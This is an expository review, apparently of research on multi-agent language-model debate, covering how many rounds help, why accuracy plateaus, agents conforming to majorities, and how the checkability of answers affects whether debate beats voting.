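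Researchers often choose three or four rounds based on earlier papers or small trials. Kaesberg and colleagues had agents talk for three rounds before voting in their main experiments, following Du and colleagues. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites the four-round plateau from Du and colleagues but uses three rounds, to match the three turns each debater had. *Reading the Room* (2026) also uses three, because one agent's gains roughly flattened at that point. Xu and colleagues chose four after a pilot with 50 questions.

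These are reasonable ways to save computation. But an experiment that uses three rounds because earlier ones did isn't new evidence that three is best, and counting it as evidence would make that number look better established than it is.

The few long debates are more informative, but their results differ. Accuracy changed little in those run by Hu and colleagues, gradually fell until the last round in those run by Kaesberg and colleagues, and kept rising in *The Value of Variance*.

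Batra and colleagues ran 600 of their questions for twelve exchanges. By the end, all three agents agreed in roughly 94–99% of the groups that had started with a disagreement, compared with about 36% when agents revised alone. Few debating agents were still changing their answers. Once every agent gives the same answer and rarely revises it, more rounds can hardly change accuracy.

### How small a difference the experiments can detect

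Most tests of debate length use too few questions to detect a difference in accuracy between one round and the next. At 80% accuracy, a score has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points with 50 questions, 4 with 100 and 2.3 with 300. In the legal tests by Nguyen and colleagues, which had 73 to 109 questions per year, one question changes the score by about one percentage point.

Comparing two rounds of the same debate is more precise than these figures suggest, because the questions and the first answers are the same. Only questions on which the majority changes between right and wrong affect the difference. If a fourth exchange in a test of 300 questions changes the majority from wrong to right on nine questions and from right to wrong on five, accuracy rises by 1.3 percentage points. But if each of those 14 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven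 would occur about 42% of the time.

When 5% of questions change in this way, a test needs about 2,000 questions for a one-point gain to reach two standard errors. The largest test in the table, by Huang and colleagues, has 1,319 questions but covers only two exchanges. Readers could judge the smaller tests better if papers reported how many answers changed in each direction. Tillmann found that many papers don't even report standard errors.

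Choosing the best round after seeing the results makes the problem worse. If five debate lengths were equally accurate and their errors were independent, the highest score would on average be about 1.2 standard errors above the true accuracy. With 300 questions, that would look like a gain of almost three percentage points. The exaggeration is smaller in practice because every round of a debate answers the same questions, but it could still create a peak of a point or two at round two, three or four.

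Sampling error is far too small to explain the 25-point jump in *From Soliloquy to Agora*, and gains tend to come early across many models and tasks. The evidence therefore suggests that exchanges after the first few add little, at least with untrained copies of one model. It doesn't support a specific optimum at three or four, and whether accuracy then holds or falls seems to vary between setups. Anyone choosing a debate length for a new task would do better to test several on that task, including a plain vote with no exchanges.

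## Why further rounds stop helping

A fifth exchange helps less than the first, even though agents can still check one another's work. This is partly for the same reason that a good vote is hard to improve on: each gain in accuracy leaves fewer agents with wrong answers to correct and more with right answers who could be misled.

### Corrections and mistakes approach a balance

Suppose each exchange corrects 30% of the agents that are wrong and misleads 10% of those that are right. If 60 of every 100 agents start out right, the first exchange corrects 12 and misleads 6, so accuracy rises to 66%. The next three exchanges raise it to 69.6%, 71.8% and 73.1%. Accuracy levels off near 75% because, at that level, an exchange would correct 30% of 25 agents and mislead 10% of 75. Both equal 7.5, so they cancel out.

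If c is the share of wrong agents corrected in each exchange and m is the share of right agents misled, accuracy approaches a limit of c/(c + m). Each exchange closes a fraction c + m of the remaining gap to that limit, which is 40% in this example. If accuracy starts above the limit, debate lowers it. With the same rates, agents that begin at 85% accuracy fall to 81% after one exchange.

Bertalanič and Fortuna measured both rates in *The Cost of Consensus*, where ten copies of a small model debated for two exchanges. They used GSM-Hard, which is school math with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which has multiple-choice questions from subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The table also shows the limit implied by the rates from the last exchange.

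| Model and test | Right to wrong (%) | Wrong to right (%) | Implied limit (%) | Agents right at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 6.9 | 18.8 | 73 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 10.9 | 8.0 | 42 | 37 |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 70.0 | 10.7 | 13 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 12.9 | 18.9 | 59 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 21.4 | 15.8 | 42 | 44 |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU-Hard | 14.8 | 17.7 | 54 | 59 |

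On MMLU-Hard, all three models were within five points of their limits after two exchanges, so a third exchange at the same rates could have added little. On GSM-Hard, Qwen was still well below its limit, and another exchange at the same rates would have added about four points.

However, the rates change during a debate. On GSM-Hard, the share of Ministral's right answers that turned wrong rose from 55.5% in the first exchange to 70.0% in the second, which lowered the limit. The calculation also treats all wrong agents alike, although an agent is much more likely to be corrected when its peers are right than when they share its mistake.

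### Agents stop giving independent evidence

Voting loses its advantage when agents repeat one another's mistakes. Effective team size measures how much of that advantage is left. It is the number of independent agents that would carry as much information as the correlated agents actually used:

effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Here N is the number of agents and r is the correlation between their answers, from 0 for independent agents to 1 for agents that always agree. The formula comes from survey research, where people from the same household or village tend to give similar answers. If each agent is right with probability p and the agents are independent, the share of agents that are right has variance p(1 − p)/N across groups. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (N − 1)r, which has the same effect as using fewer agents.

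With five agents, a correlation of r = 0.5 gives an effective team size of 1.67. If each round then halves the remaining disagreement, r rises to 0.75 after one round and 0.875 after two, and the effective team size falls to 1.25 and then 1.11. Adding agents doesn't help much either, because the effective size can never exceed 1/r, so at r = 0.5 even a thousand agents are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

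Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, give a simple account of how the correlation grows. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, whose rope-pulling experiments showed that people achieve less per person in larger groups. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the most common answer reads k peers, and each peer that holds the common answer has a small chance a of converting it. The agent keeps its own answer with probability about (1 − a)ᵏ. After T exchanges, the correlation is therefore about

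1 − (1 − r₀)(1 − a)ᵏᵀ

where r₀ is the correlation before the debate. The number of peers and the number of exchanges appear only as a product. If a is 10%, reading four peers once and reading one peer four times both leave 66% of the original disagreement. An agent in a team of ten that reads all nine peers uses up as much disagreement in one exchange as it would in nine exchanges with one peer each. That would explain why debates in which everyone reads everyone stop changing so soon.

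The derivation assumes that most agents already agree, that agents with the most common answer keep it, and that the most common answer stays the same. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested the result with Qwen2.5-7B by comparing debates in which the number of peers each agent read, multiplied by the number of rounds, was the same. On GSM-Hard, ten agents reached a correlation of 0.66 to 0.69 whether they read two peers for six rounds or four peers for three. The correlations matched much less closely in debates of one round. On MMLU-Hard, debates where this product was four ended with correlations from 0.86 to 0.97.

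The MMLU-Hard results also only weakly support the idea that debate steadily removes disagreement. The correlation was already 0.97 before the agents read each other's responses, so they had little independence to lose. After a debate among 30 agents, it was slightly lower, at 0.94. The initial correlation was probably high partly because the prompt told agents to give their answer before their reasoning, and partly because they sampled at a fairly low temperature, which makes a model's word choices less random.

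On GSM-Hard, debate raised the correlation from 0.51 to 0.78. The next table shows the effective size of teams of 30, measured here by how varied the final answers were. Thirty identical answers count as one, and an even split between two answers counts as two. In the control conditions, agents revised their answers after seeing either their own earlier answer or solutions to unrelated problems.

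| Test | Debate | Own answer | Unrelated text | Unanimous but wrong after debate (%) | Unanimous but wrong with own answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.37 | 30 | 24 |
| GSM-Hard | 1.79 | 6.10 | 6.44 | 26 | 3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.76 | 48 | 35 |

Thirty debating agents were therefore equivalent to about 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones. On GPQA, all 30 agents ended with the same wrong answer on nearly half the questions. No voting rule can recover the right answer then, and in another round each agent would see only answers that match its own.

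A stronger model made the problem worse. With Qwen2.5-32B, the effective size of 30 debating agents was 1.24 on GSM-Hard and below 1.05 on the other two tests. Extra variety at the start didn't last. In *The Cost of Consensus*, raising the temperature reduced the share of Qwen2.5-7B agents that gave the most common first answer on GSM-Hard from 58% to 50%, but after two exchanges the share was about 83% at both temperatures.

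The effect of this lost variety on accuracy is less clear. The GSM-Hard teams that saw only their own answers had an effective size three times larger than the debaters', but scored only 1.9 percentage points higher, a difference that chance could explain. Much of their variety came from agents giving different wrong numbers. When answers are classed only as right or wrong, the correlations were 0.91 for debate and 0.69 for agents that saw only their own answers. The formula then gives effective sizes of 1.1 and 1.4, a much smaller gap.

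Agents' answers can also be correlated without any influence between them, because agents tend to get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. Bertalanič and Fortuna adjusted for this by using first-round accuracy to measure each question's difficulty. On MMLU-Hard, the remaining correlation was 0.74 after debate, 0.33 when agents saw their own answers and 0.04 when they saw unrelated text. Debate seems to make agents depend on one another, even where the raw correlation hardly changes.

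### A second look may supply much of the gain

Qwen2.5-7B improved at least as much on GSM-Hard when its agents revised alone as when they debated. If the improvement comes from trying again, accuracy should level off once another attempt adds nothing new, with or without debate. The table extends the comparison to the other models and tests in *The Cost of Consensus*, and adds agents that saw unrelated text. The last three columns give the accuracy of ten-agent teams after two revisions.

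| Model and test | Single answer (%) | Debate (%) | Own answer (%) | Unrelated text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |

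Agents that saw only their own answers did better than debaters in every row, although the differences for Llama were small enough to be due to chance. Even solutions to unrelated problems helped Qwen more than its peers' solutions did. The unrelated solutions, which served as a control, may still have reminded agents how to set out a calculation, but they contained no information about the question the agents were trying to answer.

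For Qwen on GSM-Hard, much of the improvement comes from agents revising their answers alone. Before any revision, at least one of the ten agents had the right answer on only 39.7% of questions, so no vote on those answers could have scored higher. After the agents revised alone, the team scored 61.0%, so the revisions must have added at least 21 percentage points.

Nearly all of this came from the first revision. When Qwen's agents revised alone, the share of questions with at least one right answer rose from 39.7% to 70.0%, and then to 70.3%. In the debates it rose from 39.7% to 66.3%, and then fell to 64.5%. The gains leveled off in both conditions, so the agents' influence on one another can't be the only cause, although the later drop appeared only in the debates.

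The first answers in these experiments were unusually weak, so a second attempt had more to improve. The first prompt on GSM-Hard limited the work to four lines. When Bertalanič and Fortuna gave a single Qwen agent more room and told it to check its calculations, its score rose from 25.6% to 43.5% without a second attempt.

The effect was probably even stronger in the experiments with 30 agents. The prompt there asked for the answer before the calculation, so an agent could not use its own reasoning until it revised. Qwen alone scored 10.0% on GSM-Hard, and a vote among many first answers did no better. Revision raised the score to 28.2% when agents saw their own answers and 26.4% in debate.

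This may be why the result conflicts with that of Huang and colleagues, who found that GPT-3.5 became slightly less accurate on ordinary school math when it reviewed its own answers. Their model started at 75.9% accuracy, so it had much less room to improve. Reviewing an answer seems to help most when the first attempt was hurried, so it probably explains less of the gain in debates where agents reason fully from the start.

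Ministral's results on GSM-Hard need another explanation. Debate lowered its score below that of a single answer, and it also scored much worse when shown unrelated text than when shown its own answer, so the added text itself seems to have confused the model. In 56 of the 100 cases that Ministral got right when revising alone but wrong in debate, most agents had the right answer before the debate began, so those who switched to a wrong answer can't have been following the original majority.

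### When agents follow the majority

Conformity is an agent's tendency to adopt its peers' answer because they hold it, whether or not it is right. If agents conform, each round of debate spreads whichever answer is already popular. Later rounds then do little more than convert the agents who still disagree.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared votes before and after two exchanges in ten teams of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. Accuracy fell in all ten teams on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, in seven on MMLU and in four on GSM8K. Many of the changes were within the margins of error, but a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents dropped from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU.

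More agents switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and the imbalance was worse in the second exchange. Agents that had kept a right answer through the first exchange became more likely to give it up in the second. These results support the claim that longer debates can do harm, but they don't show that agents are easier to mislead than to correct. If 80 out of 100 agents are right, misleading 5% of those 80 changes four answers, while correcting 15% of the other 20 changes only three.

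An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when none of its peers shared it. Wynn and colleagues treat this as evidence of social influence. But a sensible agent would also become less confident when all its peers disagreed, because disagreement is some evidence of a mistake. We can distinguish conformity from reasonable doubt only by checking whether agents follow wrong majorities as readily as right ones.

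*The Ringelmann Effect* provides that comparison for Qwen2.5-7B in teams of ten. On MMLU-Hard, wrong agents switched to a right majority 89% of the time, while right agents switched to a wrong majority 60% of the time. On GSM-Hard, the figures were 79% and 24%. The two rates would be about equal if agents only followed the majority, and the second would be close to zero if they always recognized the better argument. Qwen was closer to the first case on MMLU-Hard's multiple-choice questions and closer to the second on GSM-Hard's math problems, perhaps because a wrong calculation is easier to spot than a wrong but plausible choice.

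Across all agents in that experiment, corrections on GSM-Hard outnumbered harmful changes by about 18 to 1, which looks like the opposite of what Wynn and colleagues found. The difference may come more from the agents' starting answers than from how easily they gave in, because few of the agents on GSM-Hard began with a right answer they could be talked out of.

*The Cost of Consensus* reports that agents adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time, but this probably overstates conformity. The measure seems to count every agent whose answer matches the majority's, including those that already had that answer. Even when the "peers" were answering unrelated questions with four options, it gave about 25%, the rate expected by chance.

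Wynn and colleagues told agents to maximize their payoff, which they would receive for each correct answer but not for wrong ones. The agents still gave up right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. Perhaps they were already trying to be correct and took their peers' agreement as evidence, in which case a stronger incentive would make no difference. The researchers conclude that no single mechanism explains all the failures, since the patterns varied so much between models and tasks.

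### Diminishing gains from good criticism

Debate might slow down even if agents judged arguments well. *Learning from Self-Debate* extends the counting model by Choi and colleagues, in which exchanges leave an agent's expected accuracy unchanged. As in the version by Zhao and colleagues, the agent adds a few extra counts, here based on its own critique of what it has read. If p is its belief in the right answer, the expected new belief is

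p + δ / (S + C)

where S is the total of its counts before the exchange and C is the number of counts the exchange adds. The critique's advantage, δ, is the number of counts it is expected to give the right answer, beyond the share that answer would get if the agent simply followed its present belief.

For example, suppose an agent starts with five counts and its belief in the right answer is 0.5. Each exchange adds five counts for the answers it reads and one for its critique. If the critique picks the right answer 80% of the time, δ is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If δ stayed at 0.3, the first four exchanges would raise the agent's belief by 2.7, 1.8, 1.3 and 1.0 percentage points. The first ten would add about 10.6 points, and the next ten only 3.2. The total gain grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of exchanges, so each doubling of that number adds about the same amount.

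The paper proves this only as a minimum gain, which on its own would allow faster growth. But the model also implies a maximum, because the critique adds a fixed number of counts. δ can't exceed that number, so the same sum also gives an upper limit on the gain.

Slower gains alone don't explain why accuracy sometimes falls, so *Learning from Self-Debate* also accounts for the agents' loss of independence, using the same formula for effective team size. Each agent slowly improves, but the vote benefits less from having several agents. Accuracy rises when the first effect is larger and falls when the second is larger.

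The theory's weak point is its assumption that agents become harder to sway as their counts grow. In the debates used to test it, each prompt contained only the latest answers, so an agent had no growing record of earlier evidence. The agents that Wynn and colleagues studied also became less firm in the second exchange. An agent might still become firmer if its own answers grew more emphatic each time, but the theory doesn't include that mechanism.

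The researchers then tried to increase δ through training. A model first wrote several solutions to a math problem. A program picked one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, and the model had to critique the conflicting solutions and give a final answer. Training rewarded correct answers at both stages. The comparison models had ordinary math training without debates. The results below are averages over four sets of competition problems, with five agents and one exchange.

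| Model | Ordinary training: vote (%) | Ordinary training: debate (%) | Debate training: vote (%) | Debate training: debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8 | 52.9 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

With debate training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy after debate rose by eight points. The first vote improved by 2.5 points, and the exchange went from lowering accuracy by 0.6 points to raising it by 4.9. The longer training doesn't seem to account for all of this gain, because a version of Qwen3-4B with debate training but fewer training steps than its comparison model scored 55.8% after debate, compared with that model's 52.9%.

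The average gives equal weight to all four tests, including two sets of only 30 problems each. On MATH500, the largest set, the exchange added 0.2 points for the trained Qwen3-8B. A vote among 32 answers from the same trained model beat the five-agent debate on the other three tests, although it used more than three times as many answers.

The trained models did better than the comparison models at every debate length tested, but on three of the four tests their accuracy still rose at first and then fell. On the fourth, MATH500, it did not rise even at first. The balance between corrections and mistakes gives a simple way to understand this. The trained Qwen3-4B corrected more wrong answers on all four tests and lost fewer right ones on three, so its limit should be higher. In the earlier illustration, correcting 40% of wrong agents and misleading 5% of right ones would raise the limit from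 75% to 89%, but the debate would reach it just as quickly.

### How to tell the explanations apart

All of these explanations predict that early exchanges help more than late ones, so a graph of accuracy by round can't show which is right. Their predictions differ more clearly on how individual agents will behave once accuracy has leveled off.

| Explanation | What agents should do in late exchanges |
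|---|---|
| Corrections balance mistakes | Keep changing their answers in both directions |
| Agents have lost their independence | Agree with one another and rarely change |
| The gain came from a second look | Level off at about the same accuracy with or without peers |
| Agents conform | Join the majority even when its arguments are bad |
| Beliefs have built up | Respond less to every argument, good or bad |

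Some of these explanations are compatible. Conformity, for example, can make agents less independent and also raises the rate at which right agents are misled. The clearest conflict is between the explanation that agents keep switching answers but the changes balance out, and the explanation that they agree and stop switching. After two exchanges on MMLU-Hard, 19% of Qwen's wrong agents and 13% of its right ones were still switching, which looks like a balance. But in the twelve-exchange debates that Batra and colleagues ran, nearly all groups ended in agreement and few agents still changed their answers. Qwen2.5-32B came close to this on GSM-Hard after only two exchanges, with 96.5% agreement and no right agent switching to a wrong answer in the second. The balance may therefore hold only for the first few exchanges, before most agents agree.

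If each group simply moves toward its first majority, accuracy levels off near that of the first vote, and extra rounds can't raise it. That would fit the many experiments in which debate ends up about as accurate as the first vote. The choice of agents and voting rule would also matter more than the number of rounds.

An experiment could test why debate stalls by giving agents a correct solution that none of them had found, either in the first exchange or after they had all settled on a wrong answer. If they accepted it equally often at both points, the debate had stalled for lack of good arguments, and new ideas should restart it. If they accepted it less often later, they had become harder to persuade. Giving other groups an equally convincing wrong solution would show whether they resisted all arguments or only bad ones. Comparing these groups with agents that had revised their answers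 the same number of times without seeing anyone else's would show whether the resistance came from agreement or from repeating an answer.

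## Which questions debate helps on

A correct solution can restart a stalled debate only if the other agents can tell it is correct, which is easier on some questions than on others. On many verifiable questions, confirming a flaw takes much less work than finding the answer. In the treasure chest problem, one agent could point out that the 35 applies to the rubies, not the emeralds, and the others could confirm this by rereading the question. A false objection would fail the same check. True corrections should therefore spread more easily than false ones, which would let debate raise accuracy.

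### Three grades of checkability

How much a debate helps depends on how much the agents can check for themselves, because they never see the answer key that the experimenter uses to score the debate.

| What agents can check | Examples | What an objection can offer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole answer, automatically | A program with tests, a formal proof | A failed test |
| Single steps | A calculation, a deduction, the wording of a law | A step that anyone can redo |
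| Only plausibility | A forecast, the quality of a paper | A reason that sounds convincing |

How easily agents can check an answer depends partly on their tools. A program could test any solution to a logic puzzle, but agents without one have to check it step by step.

Some evidence suggests that true corrections spread more easily when agents can check steps. In *The Ringelmann Effect*, agents with right answers gave in to wrong majorities much less often on math problems than on multiple-choice questions. But in the experiments by Choi and colleagues, debate did worst against voting on math. Math also suits voting, because wrong calculations tend to produce many different numbers, which splits the wrong votes.

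*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debates among three agents with votes among nine answers, using 23 small models. The two methods did about equally well on arithmetic, school math and MMLU, and the vote led by 2.3 percentage points on commonsense questions. Debate did worst where arguments are hardest to check, as the theory predicts, but it had no clear lead on any type of question.

### Knights, knaves and spies

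Logic puzzles are a good test of the argument because a wrong solution contradicts something in the puzzle. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. The agents have to work out each player's role.

The agents received an example puzzle with three players. Violet says the number of spies is odd. Uma says Violet is lying. Xavier says exactly one of Violet and Xavier is a knave. The puzzle also includes a hint, which is always true, that there is exactly one spy.

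One is an odd number, so Violet told the truth and Uma lied. Violet therefore can't be a knave. If Xavier were a knight, neither Violet nor Xavier would be a knave, and Xavier's statement would be false. If Xavier were a knave, the statement would be true. Both cases contradict the rules, so Xavier is the spy, Violet is a knight and Uma is a knave.

Suppose an agent answers instead that Violet is a knight, Uma the spy and Xavier a knave. This fits the hint and the first two statements. A peer can object that it makes Xavier a knave who tells the truth, and the others can confirm this by counting the knaves among two players. They can just as quickly reject a bad objection, such as that Xavier can't be the spy because Xavier lied, since the rules allow spies to lie.

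The gap in difficulty between finding a solution and checking one grows as the puzzle gets larger. With eight players and exactly one spy, there are 1,024 possible solutions, but checking one means comparing it with eight statements and the hint.

Wu and colleagues created 1,800 puzzles with four to nine players and ran 100 of them in each setup. Each agent first solved the puzzle alone. The agents then discussed the players one at a time, and each agent revised its solution after every discussion. At the end, a majority vote decided each player's role, and a stronger model, such as GPT-5, broke ties.

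The standard team consisted of GPT-5 nano, Qwen-Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The researchers varied six factors: the number of agents, the choice of models, whether agents saw one another's confidence scores, the order of discussion, the number of passes through the players, and the size of the puzzle. The table shows how often the team's vote and the average agent were right before and after debate.

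| Players | Vote before (%) | Vote after (%) | Average agent before (%) | Average agent after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3 | 69.3 | 35.3 | 77.1 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 46.7 | 27.1 | 55.6 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 36.0 | 22.7 | 44.9 |

These gains are very large, but the first vote was an unusually weak baseline because it was right less often than the average agent. Voting on each role separately can combine parts of different solutions into one that no agent proposed, and two weak agents can outvote a strong one. The table also doesn't show whether the team beat its strongest member working alone.

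Extra attempts may also explain part of the gain. On a four-player puzzle, each agent responds once at the start, twice for each player and once at the end, so a team of three produces 30 responses. A fair comparison would include a vote among 30 independent solutions, or agents that revised just as often without seeing each other's responses.

Wu and colleagues fitted a regression to 745 debates to find out what predicted the share of roles a team got right. Teams that started 10 points higher ended about 6 points higher, other things being equal. Each additional player in the puzzle lowered accuracy by 3 points. A fourth agent added 6.6 points, but that agent was the strongest available model, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of team size. A second pass, visible confidence scores and the order of discussion had no significant effect.

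Teams that began without a clear majority did 8.5 points better, perhaps because the agents had no popular answer to follow. Majorities were hard to overturn. Wu and colleagues measured each agent separately and found that those that started in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. Of those that started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up right 34.4% of the time, GPT-5 mini 30.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only 3.6%.

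These figures may understate how persuasive a correct minority is, because in some cases where the majority was wrong, no agent had the right answer. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, which counted whole teams, teams of identical agents overturned 42.9% of wrong initial majorities, and mixed teams overturned 63.7%. Still, the puzzle results show that a checkable objection helps only if the agents check it, and the weakest model rarely seems to have done so.

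Wu and colleagues also had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the agents' arguments. Agents that followed sound arguments ended up right more than 90% of the time, while most of those that did not were right less than 55% of the time. But DeepSeek-R1's instructions included the correct solution, so its ratings may partly reflect whether an agent was right.

### Law and etiquette

Legal questions are harder to check. An agent can quote the relevant article, but the other agents may still disagree about what it implies. In *L-MAD*, Nguyen and colleagues gave three agents articles from the Japanese Civil Code and asked whether the articles supported a statement. The table shows average accuracy on 264 exam questions from three years.

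| Model | Vote among three answers (%) | Debate, then vote (%) | Debate until consensus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0 | 89.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.7 | 84.8 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0 | 85.2 | 88.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1 | 68.5 | 64.5 |

Debate helped two models and clearly hurt the weakest. The vote was a weak baseline because the researchers sampled its three answers at a very low temperature, so they were probably nearly identical. The debaters also had different legal roles, so the gains don't come only from exchanging arguments.

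One successful debate was about whether someone could cancel a certain legal act. An agent working alone read the main clause of Article 102, which rules this out, but missed the exception that follows. In the debate, an agent pointed out the exception, and the others could confirm it by reading the text.

Another debate went wrong over a similar objection. The statement was that someone who holds real estate as a pledge pays its management costs unless the contract provides otherwise. All three agents correctly said that Article 357 supported this. In the second round, one objected that the article contains no exception for contracts, and all three changed their answers. The objection was accurate about the wording, but the agents were wrong to conclude from it that the statement was wrong, and they couldn't settle whether it was by rereading the article.

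Errors like this may help explain why longer discussions lowered accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues call this pattern "over-deliberation drift," in which agents raise unnecessary doubts because they are asked to keep criticizing answers.

*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* covers questions on which agents have even less to check. Two models read about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries and judged whether a character's behavior was acceptable in the story's country. If they still disagreed after exchanging feedback, a larger model decided. With Llama-3 and Gemma-2 as the debaters, accuracy was 79.7% after one exchange, and 79.3%, 79.5%, 78.5% and 79.5% after two, three, four and five.

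One exchange gave the highest score, but the standard error is about 0.8 points, so the curve is best described as flat. The larger model scored 79.2% alone and 80.1% after reviewing its own answer. Part of this pair's accuracy came from the larger model's rulings. After one exchange, Gemma-2's own answers were right 76.7% of the time and Llama-3's 66.5%. But another small model, SeaLLM-3, rose from 68.1% alone to 79.5% after debating EXAONE-3, before the larger model settled any disagreements. Debate alone can therefore raise a small model to about the larger model's accuracy.

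Some evidence suggests that discussion can also help when agents can judge only plausibility. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), six groups of three models discussed and rated each of 100 papers. Deliberation brought their ratings closer to the verdicts of human experts. But those verdicts are themselves judgments, so the models may have become better at predicting what experts think without becoming better at judging papers.

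### Why agreement is not verification

When agents can't check an answer, they may treat agreement as a substitute for checking. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether agreement can replace checking. For each question, they collected 25 answers from each of five models at each of two temperatures. The models had between 4 and 235 billion parameters. The questions covered facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events, and all had two possible answers.

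None of five methods for combining answers, including majority voting and weighting answers by the models' confidence, consistently beat a single answer. On BoolQ, a set of factual questions, a majority vote among 25 answers improved one model's accuracy by six points and the other models' by at most about two. On questions about events after the models' training data ended, every method did about as well as guessing.

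The results were worst on 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Random guessing would be right half the time, but the five models averaged between 10% and 28%, and voting didn't help. The exam's creators had removed questions that leading models could answer, which may explain why accuracy was so far below chance. The results also show that when models share a mistake, more answers make the group look more certain without making it more accurate.

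Models can agree even when a question has no correct answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed them random strings of characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs made the same choice noticeably more often than chance, with correlations of up to 0.35. The models were also better at predicting what other models would answer than at identifying what was true.

These experiments tested votes, and the models never saw one another's arguments. The results also make voting look worse than it is in one respect. The researchers consider questions with two options the most favorable setting for a vote, but every wrong answer to such a question is the same, while on questions with many possible wrong answers, errors can split the vote against the right one. The researchers attribute the success of voting in math to programs that filter out wrong answers, yet in the experiments by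 Huang and colleagues, a vote among nine answers easily beat a single answer without any such program.

Agreement between different models can be more informative. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had several models help choose among 12 solutions written by another model. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a US math competition, choosing by consensus did as well as picking a correct solution whenever there was one. But the method can't correct errors that all the models share.

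Disagreement is also useful as a warning that an answer may be wrong. In the legal debates, some models' unanimous answers were right about 70% of the time, while split votes were right only 48% of the time, no better than guessing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest sending the split cases to a human expert. But even unanimous answers need checking at that error rate, and *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* warns against treating agreement as proof.

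### Easy questions and hard ones

Debate can recover a right answer that the vote missed only if at least one agent has it. If three agents answer independently, exactly one of them is right on only 0.7% of questions when each is right 95% of the time, on 37.5% when each is right half the time, and on 13.5% when each is right 5% of the time. Debate therefore has the most chances to help on questions of medium difficulty. When agents tend to make the same errors, it has even fewer chances to help on hard questions.

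Experiments partly support this. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, single agents scored 91.2% on arithmetic, and debate reached 91.5%. Zhao and colleagues found that debate beat voting by more in settings where voting more often missed a correct answer that some agent had given. With Qwen3-4B, debate beat a 20-answer vote by 3.2 points on graduate-level science questions, where the vote scored 49.1%. On competition math, where the vote scored above 90%, the difference was at most 1.5 points in either direction.

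The largest gain in that experiment came on the small set of morality questions, whose answers are probably the hardest to check. This suggests that room for improvement can matter more than how easily answers can be checked.

On very hard questions, debate can turn a shared mistake into a confident consensus. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu studied groups of agents answering science questions from ARC and questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, the final consensus was right 71–100% of the time when most agents started right, but at most 32% of the time when most started wrong. Hu could test only a few cases with a correct minority, and in those the majority outvoted it 71–100% of the time. Using more agents didn't help.

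In the main procedure, though, agents saw only how many peers had chosen each answer, with no arguments. The results therefore apply to agents that have no arguments to check, and debates with good arguments could do better.

Hu also explains that it is hard to block only the harmful changes, because a change is harmful exactly when the first answer was right. A filter would therefore have to identify which first answers were right. Debate would be much less necessary for a model that could do this reliably.

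Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, combine difficulty and checkability in one condition. Suppose a proposer is right with probability p, and a critic judges its answer correctly with probability v. If the critic spots an error, the proposer fixes it with probability f. If the critic wrongly rejects a right answer, the proposer spoils it. Debate then helps when

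(1 − p) × v × f > p × (1 − v)

Debate helps when it corrects more wrong answers than it ruins right ones. With a critic that is right 80% of the time and a proposer that can fix half its errors, debate helps only if the proposer is right less than two-thirds of the time. If the proposer is right 90% of the time and can still fix half its errors, the critic has to be right about 95% of the time for debate to help.

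### When a program can check the answer

The condition is easiest to meet when a program can test the whole answer, but then debate may be unnecessary. Suppose a model solves a programming problem on 20% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, at least one of nine will succeed 87% of the time, and a complete set of tests will identify it. Debating the nine solutions would take more compute and could lead the agents to choose a worse one.

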